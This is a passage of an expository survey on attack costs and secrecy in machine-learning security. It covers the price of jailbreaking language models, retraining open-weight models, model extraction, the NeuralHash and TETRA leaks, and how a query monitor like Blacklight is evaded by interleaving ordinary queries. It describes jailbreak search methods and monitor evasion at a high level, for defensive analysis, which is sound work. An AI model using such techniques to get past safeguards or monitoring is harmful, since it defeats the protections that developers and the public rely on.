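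Carlini and several of the researchers who had attacked InstaHide solved the challenge perfectly that year, in *NeuraCrypt Is Not Private*. They started with an advantage of about 1% over guessing and increased it step by step until they had broken the scheme completely. They did not need to guess the secret parameters, just as a person can solve a cryptogram without trying all 26! keys. They also showed that the scheme did not meet its own privacy definitions.

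### What encryption has that these schemes lack

Encryption has a precise definition of security. In a standard version, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which it was. The cipher is secure if no efficient attacker guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. Huang and colleagues called encodings of different images indistinguishable, but their evidence was overlapping histograms and a statistical test. A comparison network is right about 91% of pairs, which shows how little such tests can establish. Carlini complained that before the challenge appeared, InstaHide made no privacy claim specific enough to disprove.

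A useful encoding may be unable to hide which of two candidate images produced it, as the definition of privacy requires. Carlini and colleagues proved this for encodings that anyone can produce and that support learning many unrelated properties of an image. Suppose an attacker trains 20 classifiers on encoded images, one to detect animals, another to detect outdoor scenes, and so on. Even if each classifier is often wrong, their combined outputs reveal enough about the original image for the attacker to tell which candidate it was. The proof does not rule out an encoding that prevents the attacker from reconstructing an unknown image, which is a weaker form of privacy.

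Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, avoids this problem because the results stay encrypted until someone with the key decrypts them. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Both have proofs of security, but Huang and colleagues estimated in 2020 that such methods slow training by orders of magnitude.

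Many cryptographic systems also have a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the system can solve a well-studied problem. Garg and colleagues' classifier for signed inputs has one, because any successful attack on it yields a forged signature. InstaHide lacks one, because its theorem shows that a problem is hard for some images but not that an attacker has to solve it. AES also lacks a reduction, and confidence in it comes from decades of direct attacks by cryptanalysts. Carlini notes that designers keep such ciphers as simple as possible to make them easier to analyse.

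A good cipher's output reveals nothing useful about its key or message, even to an attacker who has seen many encryptions of chosen messages. InstaHide flips pixel signs at random, which resembles a one-time pad. It would be one if every pixel were 1 or −1, because each encoded pixel would then be equally likely to be 1 or −1, whatever the image. But a pixel of 0.24 becomes 0.24 or −0.24, so the attacker learns its absolute value. A true one-time pad would hide that too, but a network could then learn nothing from the encoded images.

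## Measurements of what an attack on a model costs

Breaking the InstaHide challenge took less than $20 of GPU time, too little to deter anyone who wanted hospital scans. But a defence that can be broken at a known price may still be useful if attackers would spend more than they gain. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that defenders of language models should aim to make attacks costly enough to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness. They take the idea from older work on computer security, which measures a system's strength by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it.

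Whether a price deters anyone depends on four quantities:

- the attacker's cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate (an attempt that costs $1 and works 2% of the time costs $50 per success on average);
- the value of a success to the attacker;
- the number of times that the attacker, or anyone else, can use one successful attack;
- the defender's added cost in money, delay or lost accuracy, which honest users usually share.

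### The price of a thousandfold delay

Suppose a defence increases the computation an attack needs from one GPU-minute to 1,000, or about 17 GPU-hours. One minute is a realistic starting point, since the slowest of the three attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran took between one and three GPU-minutes per harmful request. Carlini's bill for the InstaHide attack works out at about $1.60 an hour for a data-centre GPU in 2020. At that rate, the attacker's cost per use is as follows.

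| Uses of one successful attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 cents | $27 |
| 100 | 0.027 cents | 27 cents |
| 10,000 | 0.00027 cents | 0.27 cents |

Suppose also that each success earns the attacker 5 cents. If the attack works on only one input, as an adversarial example for a single image does, the defence turns a small profit into a loss of nearly $27, and a rational attacker gives up. But if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, using it 10,000 times earns $500, and the defence reduces that by only about 5%. The attacker could also avoid the delay by renting a thousand GPUs for the same $27, if the work divides evenly among them.

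A defence may well cost the defender more than it costs the attacker. If it adds a hundredth of a cent to each of a million daily queries, the defender spends $100 a day to make an attacker spend $27 once. The money may be better spent on finding and fixing successful attacks quickly, which limits how often anyone can use them.

### Charging for every attempt

Some defences add computation to every attempt an attacker makes. Slow password hashing is the best-known example. A website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. When someone logs in, the website hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the list of hashes can test guesses in the same way. At 10<sup>11</sup> guesses a second, one GPU can try every password of eight random lower-case letters in about two seconds. If the website chooses a hash that takes a million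 times as much work, the search takes 24 days, while an honest user still waits a fraction of a second.

The website also mixes a different random value, called a salt, into each password before hashing it, so the thief has to repeat the search for every user instead of running it once for the whole list.

Each guess takes the thief as much work as it takes the website. The method helps the website only because an honest user needs one guess and the thief may need billions. Making each hash a million times slower adds about 20 bits to the password's strength, and the website can double the work again as computers get faster. The method does little to protect a password like "123456", because the thief will try it first.

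*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a defence against model extraction, which means copying a model by collecting its answers to many queries. Users must solve a computational puzzle before they can read each answer. The system estimates how much information each account has extracted and sets harder puzzles for accounts that have extracted more than expected. It does not alter the answers, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

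If an attacker needed 100,000 answers and each puzzle took ten seconds, the puzzles would take about 12 days of computing and cost roughly $440 at the rate above. This would deter someone who valued the copy at $100, but not a competitor who would otherwise spend millions on training. An attacker who spread the queries over many accounts might also get easier puzzles.

A jailbreak usually has no charge of this kind. Once someone has found it, each use costs about as much as an ordinary query.

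### How attack costs grow with training and model size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how an attack's success changes as the attacker and the defender use more computation. They tested language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. The attacks added a short string to each text.

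The attack success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, with no jump in difficulty like the one between six and seven rounds of AES. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters, but on spam, making a model more than 50 times larger increased the attack success rate.

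Adversarial training helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. In one comparison on spam, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining computation succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Because the attack must be run separately on each text, attacking ten texts takes as much computation as the adversarial training, which is done only once.

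However, to keep the attack success rate at 2%, the defender had to more than double the training each time the attacker doubled the computation. If doubling the training multiplied the computation an attacker needs by √2, or about 1.4, then multiplying it by a thousand would take about a million times as much training. A cipher's designer gets the same increase by adding ten bits to the key.

Howe and colleagues found that this comparison became more favourable to the defender as models grew, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continued. They tested one kind of defence, mostly on classifiers. Models trained to resist attack strings at the end of a text remained vulnerable to strings at the beginning.

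Ehghaghi and colleagues compared how much computation different attacks on chat models need. One attack follows the model's gradients, another has a second language model rewrite the request, and the one that needs the least computation uses ready-made templates. The table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which each attack had succeeded on half of the harmful requests.

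| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Gradient-based | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

Attacking the largest model takes 20 times as much compute as attacking the smallest when the attacker uses gradients, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. An attacker who can choose will use templates, so the smaller increase is the relevant one. The defender has to run a model about 15 times as large for every user.

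Further training sometimes reduced the computation an attack needed. The template attack on the model Tulu 3 needed 52.4 trillion operations after the first stage of instruction training but only 25.7 trillion after the last. A version of Qwen3 with extra safety training took slightly more computation to attack with templates but was much easier to attack with gradients. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that its training had covered only attacks in natural language. They allowed at most ten steps per attack and did not adapt the attacks to particular defences, so a determined attacker might need less computation.

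### Whether longer reasoning helps

A defender can also use more computation on each query. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason step by step before answering. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker might, for example, want the answer 42 whatever the problem was.

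The attack success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, even when the attacker used longer prompts or more attempts. The model had not been trained against the attacks. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so some of the extra computation would be useful even without attacks.

The benefit of more reasoning was much less reliable when attackers asked for help with harmful activities. More reasoning helps a model apply clear rules, but the rules for such requests are often ambiguous, so attackers could find wordings for which an answer did not clearly break a rule.

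Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but only when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A model that hides its reasoning therefore depends on a secret that the defender cannot simply replace, as they could a key, and Wu and Xiang point out that attackers can sometimes extract it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, such as after adversarial training, so it is a poor substitute for other defences.

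### Retraining an open-weight model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its parameters, so the developer cannot rely on filters or monitoring. Developers can try to make the model tamper-resistant, meaning that an attacker needs a lot of further training to restore a dangerous ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistance methods within several hundred training steps.

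O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about potentially dangerous biology before training. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word), more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. Filtering did not harm unrelated abilities and took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

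The result is a large improvement, but the attack still used little computing power. It took about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. One GPU would finish in about nine hours at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a plausible rate for a modern data-centre GPU. The original training used 550 billion tokens, over 1,800 times as many as the attack. The tests therefore don't show how well the models would resist an attacker who could run a GPU cluster for a day.

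To teach a model a subject it has never learned, an attacker has to find and prepare the right texts, which may be harder than renting a GPU, so computation is probably not the main obstacle here. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

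### Expert hours

For a hosted model, a skilled person's time may be scarcer than GPU time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time government testers needed to find universal jailbreaks for two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

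This fortyfold increase is only a little over five bits in cryptographic terms, but it could matter a great deal in practice, because few casual users would work for seven hours and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. The institute attributes the improvement to additional layers of safeguards, not to the models' greater ability. Its experts still found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

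Protection also varies by type of misuse and by model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (a group that attacks systems to test them), reported that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In 2026, according to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

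These times come from different subjects and systems, and from one unusually experienced team, so they do not form a reliable trend. They measure how long it takes to get answers the developer wanted to prevent, but not whether those answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak in dollars. They randomly combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 candidate attacks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. In July 2026 they tried all 1,500 on four leading models. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

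| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The estimate multiplies the price of a query by the number of queries per candidate jailbreak and the number of candidates an attacker must try. It assumes the attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and runs about a hundred only if the first results are promising. Finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for chemical weapons would cost this attacker $102. Running the full test on every candidate would raise the cost to $719.

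Expertise made a larger difference to the search. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has the researchers' software, so Timm and colleagues recommend using them to compare models, not as absolute prices for everyone.

The figure of $14,200 is a lower limit on the cost of finding a successful attack by trying random candidates. When 1,000 such candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would succeed, and at that rate finding one would cost about $14,200. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so other attacks may be cheaper. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks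 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can spend far more than this on looking for weaknesses. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Even at $1.60 an hour, that would cost over $1.1 million. The expense is easier to justify for a model with many users, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak that the search missed.

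### Safety cases that rely on attacker effort

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might argue that the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant stays below a chosen threshold. Part of the evidence comes from measurements of effort:

1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
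2. Members of a red team try to get them answered. For each member, the developer plots the number of successful requests against the time spent.
3. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards tested separately, such as banning accounts, and extrapolates them into a smooth trendline.

Measuring an attack's success rate at increasing levels of effort is more informative than reporting a single rate, because it shows how much an attacker gains from continuing. But the developer must also make assumptions about attackers that the tests cannot confirm.

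The red team may be less persistent than a real attacker. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes to compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. Giving the red team full knowledge follows Kerckhoffs's principle, but nobody knows how many hours of a real attacker's effort that knowledge replaces.

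A smooth trendline may also be misleading if attackers find universal jailbreaks. An attacker might get no answers for seven hours and then get all of them within minutes. Extrapolating from the first five hours would not predict this.

Sharing is probably the hardest problem for an argument from effort. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and 999 of them will give up after an hour. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find, all but one will give up. But if that person posts it online, the other 999 need only a few minutes each. The developer must therefore estimate both how long the first attacker would take and how quickly it would notice and block a shared jailbreak. Attackers could also avoid the work altogether by using a less protected model with similar abilities.

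Google DeepMind acknowledges that current tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### Why the price falls

A fixed-budget defence gets weaker even if nobody changes it, because hardware gets cheaper, as it did for attacks on DES, and better algorithms achieve more with the same computation, as in the AI agents' attacks on Meta SecAlign. Sharing a weakness can have an immediate effect, since a known weakness was enough for the institute's 10-minute jailbreak.

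Automation may soon make expert hours a poor measure of what an attack costs. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AI agents have also become much better at other kinds of attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building and expected to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The test targeted a network rather than a model's safeguards, but finding jailbreaks also takes skilled trial and error, which an agent could do cheaply.

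A thousandfold increase in the price of an attack lasts about ten years if the price halves every year, and three years if it falls tenfold every year. Either period might be enough for a hosted model that its developer will soon replace. But open-weight models stay in circulation, and their developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Safeguards can be valuable even if they only delay attackers. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so safeguards on today's leading models will not keep that ability from attackers permanently. They may provide an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare before the ability becomes widely available. For this purpose, the safeguards need to last only until those preparations are complete.

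A claim about such a defence should therefore include a date, what counts as success, what the attacker knows, which attacks the testers tried, and how much computation, money and expert time they spent. It should give the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of each use, with an estimate of how many uses are possible before the defender responds. The results of Timm and colleagues support roughly this claim about GPT-5.6 Sol: in July 2026, an attacker who already had their software and tried random combinations of their 67 techniques would have had to spend an average of at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, which others could then have used for little more than the price of a query until OpenAI blocked it.

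## Secrecy and attackers in deployed systems

Testers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle assume that attackers will learn how a defence works, and most also assume that attackers will work hard to beat it. Deployed systems provide some evidence on both assumptions. Secret designs have repeatedly come out, sometimes at little cost. There is much less evidence that attackers outside research compute gradients or run long searches against machine-learning systems, and some researchers conclude that the standard tests are unrealistic.

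### How TETRA's secret ciphers came out

Police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries use the TETRA radio standard. The European standards body ETSI published most of the standard in the 1990s but kept the ciphers secret. Manufacturers could see them only after signing a non-disclosure agreement and had to make their radios resist reverse engineering. For over twenty years nobody published an in-depth study of TETRA's security.

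Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, describe how they extracted three of the four main ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio and its software:

1. They used a bug in the radio's modem interface to run their own code on its main processor.
2. From there they took over a second processor, which ran the ciphers inside a protected area.
3. The radio stored the cipher code in encrypted form, under AES. By timing how long it took to decrypt inputs of their choice, they worked out the AES keys.
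4. They decrypted the code and rewrote it as an ordinary program.

The third step recovered the keys from the radio's timing, without breaking AES itself. The three researchers work at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security consultancy, which started the project in January 2021 and first contacted the Dutch cybersecurity authorities that December.

The extracted code revealed that TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits. Trying all the compressed keys took 52 seconds on a GTX 1080, an old gaming card, and recovering the full 80-bit key took seven minutes. Some people suggested that 32 bits might have been enough in the mid-1990s, so the researchers also ran the attack on a laptop from 1998. Midnight Blue attributes such weakened ciphers mostly to export controls in force when they were designed.

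The same work revealed TEA2, a cipher for European emergency services, and Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in it. TEA2 uses all 80 bits of its key, so an eavesdropper who knows the algorithm still has to search for the key. TEA1's security depended on nobody learning the algorithm, because an eavesdropper who knows it hardly has to search at all.

After the extraction, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum told the group that an anonymous source had already given them TEA1 and TEA2. The Bochum researchers had noticed the same weakness and did not intend to publish it. Meijer and colleagues think that hostile states probably had the design too, while the customers who relied on it knew nothing about it.

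Midnight Blue had recommended adding end-to-end encryption on top of TETRA's own ciphers to protect against the TEA1 flaw. In 2025 the group extracted one such encryption product from a popular Sepura radio. According to the group's talk description for WHY2025, a hacker camp, one variant reduces its 128-bit key to 56 bits, the length of a DES key. Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025) notes that it is unclear who uses this product or whether they know about the weakness.

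### Apple's NeuralHash

In 2021 Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse before users uploaded them to iCloud. Its main component, NeuralHash, is a neural network that turns a picture into a 96-bit hash. Unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if one pixel changes, this hash is supposed to stay the same after small edits. The user's device would compute the hash and compare it with an encrypted list.

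A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found the network hidden in an existing version of the iPhone's software and published a way to run it elsewhere. Another user had produced two unrelated pictures with the same hash by 18 August, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021).

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and attacked it with gradients. They made a stand-in for Apple's list from 20,580 pictures of dogs, then altered 10,000 other pictures so that each would match the nearest hash on the list. They succeeded with 91% of the pictures, after an average of 1,190 steps. If the hashes behaved like random numbers, trying pictures at random would take about 2<sup>82</sup> attempts to match any hash on a list of that length.

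Avoiding a match was easier than forcing one. Struppek and colleagues changed the hash of every picture with hardly visible alterations, in about five steps on average. Someone without the network could use an image editor to make a more obvious change, since mirroring a picture changed 29% of its hash bits on average. Attackers therefore did not need the leak to avoid a match, but it let them do so while leaving the picture almost untouched, and it made deliberate matches practical.

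Apple replied that the extracted network was not the version it would use. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argues that people should expect attackers to learn the final version too, unless Apple made a real effort to hide it. To make it harder to frame an innocent user with a false match, Apple also encrypted the list with its own key and planned to check matches with a second, secret hash and have people review those that remained. These protections don't stop a user from altering a picture to avoid a match, although a user could also avoid the scan by turning off iCloud uploads.

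### What leaks from a company's servers

A model that stays on a company's servers is harder to extract than one on every customer's phone, but it can still leak. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, left source code and security credentials on a misconfigured server, where outsiders could have used them to download information about its models. Proofpoint, an email-security company, attached its spam model's scores to the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent it many emails, trained a substitute model on the scores, and used the substitute to design messages that got past the real one.

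Even a correctly configured interface can reveal part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI language models by sending ordinary queries. The final layer is a fixed matrix. The model multiplies a list of internal numbers by this matrix to produce a much longer list of scores, one for how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

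Suppose the model has 100,000 tokens and 2,048 internal numbers. Once an attacker has collected the scores for 2,048 varied prompts, the scores for any further prompt are a weighted sum of those already collected. By counting how many prompts it takes to reach this point, the attacker learns the number 2,048, called the model's width. The attacker can also recover the matrix from the same data, up to a change of coordinates.

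Companies revealed only the scores of the few most likely tokens. But their interfaces also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, so an attacker could raise a few unlikely tokens to the top, read their scores, and repeat until they had every token's score.

| OpenAI model | Part of the model | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada and babbage | Entire final layer | under $20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Width only | under $200 |
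| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Entire final layer | under $2,000 (estimated, not carried out) |

The final layer is a small part of a large model, so recovering it falls far short of white-box access. OpenAI and Google also changed their interfaces to make the attack harder, which Motorola could not do so easily for radios already in use. Imitating a whole model can be cheap if the model is simpler. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports that copies of commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines, can be trained for under $300. It also reports that Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's, probably because a public component revealed which open model Cohere's resembled.

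These cases show that leaks are common enough to plan for, but not how often they happen, because secrets that are kept produce no incidents to report. The radio ciphers and NeuralHash were especially exposed because anyone could buy a device containing them and study it for as long as they liked.

### The case that real attackers are weaker

The attacker in a typical laboratory test knows everything about an image classifier but may change each pixel only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright detector, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can write a message from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving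 car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works without any knowledge of machine learning.

This criticism suggests that real attackers usually know less about the model than the standard tests assume, but have more freedom in what they can change.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system passed some 9,000 phishing pages to human analysts because it could not confidently classify them. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 "evasive" pages more closely and found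 techniques known for decades. Eykholt and colleagues list blurring, cropping and misspelling among them.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries, as research papers usually do, therefore misses much of what an attack requires. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

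People who build machine-learning systems often share the critics' view. Apruzzese and colleagues began their project after Kathrin Grosse presented an extensive survey of practitioners, who apparently found little to worry about in most of this research. Audience members from industry summed up their experience as "Real attackers guess". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to making models robust. Such surveys show how companies rank a risk, not how large it is. Raff and colleagues add that most practitioners are completely unfamiliar with these attacks, which makes their lack of concern less reassuring.

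### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues make the economic case against robust models with a simple formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, attacks give the robust model no extra trouble, and all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth having only if

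z < A × p.

For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate. This figure excludes the cost of training the robust version.

Measured accuracies make the requirement stricter. Eykholt and colleagues trained two versions of a classifier on CIFAR-10. The ordinary version correctly classified 93.1% of unaltered images and 2.3% of images under a gradient-based attack. The adversarially trained version correctly classified 82.6% and 51.6%, respectively. If errors on both kinds of image count equally, adversarial training reduces total errors only when attacks make up more than about 17.5% of inputs.

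The answer depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack and an ordinary mistake do equal damage. If the attack does 100 times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. Raff and colleagues accept that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. Their recommendation against robust models for most companies is therefore strongest where errors do little damage and attacks are rare, and much weaker for an AI agent that can send money or delete files.

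*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients, and the system is not designed to answer their queries. The researchers argue that the most practical attacks change the traffic without any knowledge of the model. On this view, an operator learns more from a black-box test with simple changes than from a white-box test, and resource-intensive protection against gradient-based attacks is mostly wasted.

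### What records of attacks leave out

Attackers may use old tricks because they still work. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves argue that real attackers choose whichever successful strategy takes the least effort. If a phishing detector learned to recognise blurred logos and misspelled names, an automated search might become the easiest option left. Attacks on today's weakly defended systems are therefore a poor guide to the attacks a stronger defence would face, especially as AI agents reduce the expertise a search requires.

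The phishing sample would also miss strong attacks, because it contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A well-optimised page would make the detector confident that it was harmless, so no analyst would have looked at it. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies over ten months. The companies knew about these messages only because the recipients had reported them.

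Eavesdropping on TETRA leaves even less evidence, because somebody can record TEA1 traffic and decrypt it at home without leaving a trace. Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that anyone has exploited the flaws it found, but one would expect none even if many people had. This weakens any argument based on the absence of known incidents, though it does not provide an example of a gradient-based attack. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

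An attacker can search for inputs that defeat a model without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the most successful ones and repeats the process. The researchers assume this attacker otherwise follows much the same procedure as their gradient-based attack. The people who succeeded in every scenario of Nasr and colleagues' contest also had no gradients.

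The main logical reply is that a defence that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand weaker ones, because a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one, as Gilmer and colleagues put it. This holds only when both attackers may make the same changes, so robustness to small pixel changes does not help with a stop sign lying on the ground. The converse does not hold, because a defence that fails a white-box test may still stop most of the people who would try to beat it.

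### Query limits, bans and other controls

The realism objection is most convincing about that second limit. Companies surround a deployed model with other controls, which can prevent attacks that would work in a laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as large numbers of automated queries. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The result depends on several layers and is not immediate, so a spammer learns little from each attempt.

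Eykholt and colleagues object that researchers let attackers ignore such controls. Their example is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse knows everything about the detection model and much of the week's access log. Even a test that gave the attacker only partial knowledge used about 24,700 log entries, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. A member of the IT staff might know enough, but could also bypass the detector.

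One experiment tested monitoring with a detector called Blacklight, which stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm if a new one resembled any of them too closely. While Blacklight was running, an adversarially trained classifier was attacked 100 times with each of two methods. Without Blacklight, every attack eventually succeeded. The attacker then tried to hide by sending ordinary images between attempts.

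| Ordinary images between attempts | Gradient-based attacks stopped | Query-only attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| 7 | 86 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| 15 | 80 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| 35 | 75 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| More than 35 | almost none | almost none |

Monitoring stopped most attackers who did not know about it, but almost none who knew enough to send many ordinary images between rounds of the attack. Without monitoring, the query-only attack needed about 15 rounds on average, so sending 50 ordinary images between rounds would add roughly 700 queries. The added cost is trivial if each query costs a fraction of a cent, but the extra queries are a serious obstacle if the service allows only 20 a day. The defender can change the length of the detector's memory as if it were a key, but it has few plausible values, and an attacker who overestimates it only wastes some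 queries.

Eykholt and colleagues value monitoring partly because it gives the defender time to react, for example by banning the attacker's account. An attacker may respond by spreading queries over several accounts, and the detector then has to compare each user's queries with everyone else's. How well bans work therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account.

None of these controls affects an attacker who has a copy of the model. Anyone with NeuralHash on a laptop can run thousands of steps without querying Apple. Query limits therefore work only if the model does not leak, and a tester who relies on them should also measure what happens after a leak.

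### Secrecy as an extra layer

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep some details secret. Meijer and colleagues say that the exposure of a secret cipher need not be fatal, as long as the system does not rely on the cipher staying secret. A designer can check whether it does by asking what an attacker would still have to do after learning the secret.

| Secret | What remains after it comes out |
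|---|---|
| TEA1 cipher | A search through 2<sup>32</sup> keys, which takes about a minute |
| TEA2 cipher | A search for an 80-bit key |
| NeuralHash, against false matches | An encrypted list, a second hash and human review |
| NeuralHash, against evasion | Almost nothing |
| Width of a language model | All the model's other protections |

Secrecy was the whole defence for TEA1 and nearly the whole defence against careful evasion of NeuralHash. In the other cases it was an extra layer, which can be worth having because getting past it takes time and many attackers will not bother. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. *Can't Hide Behind the API* likewise recommends that companies not reveal which open model they started from.

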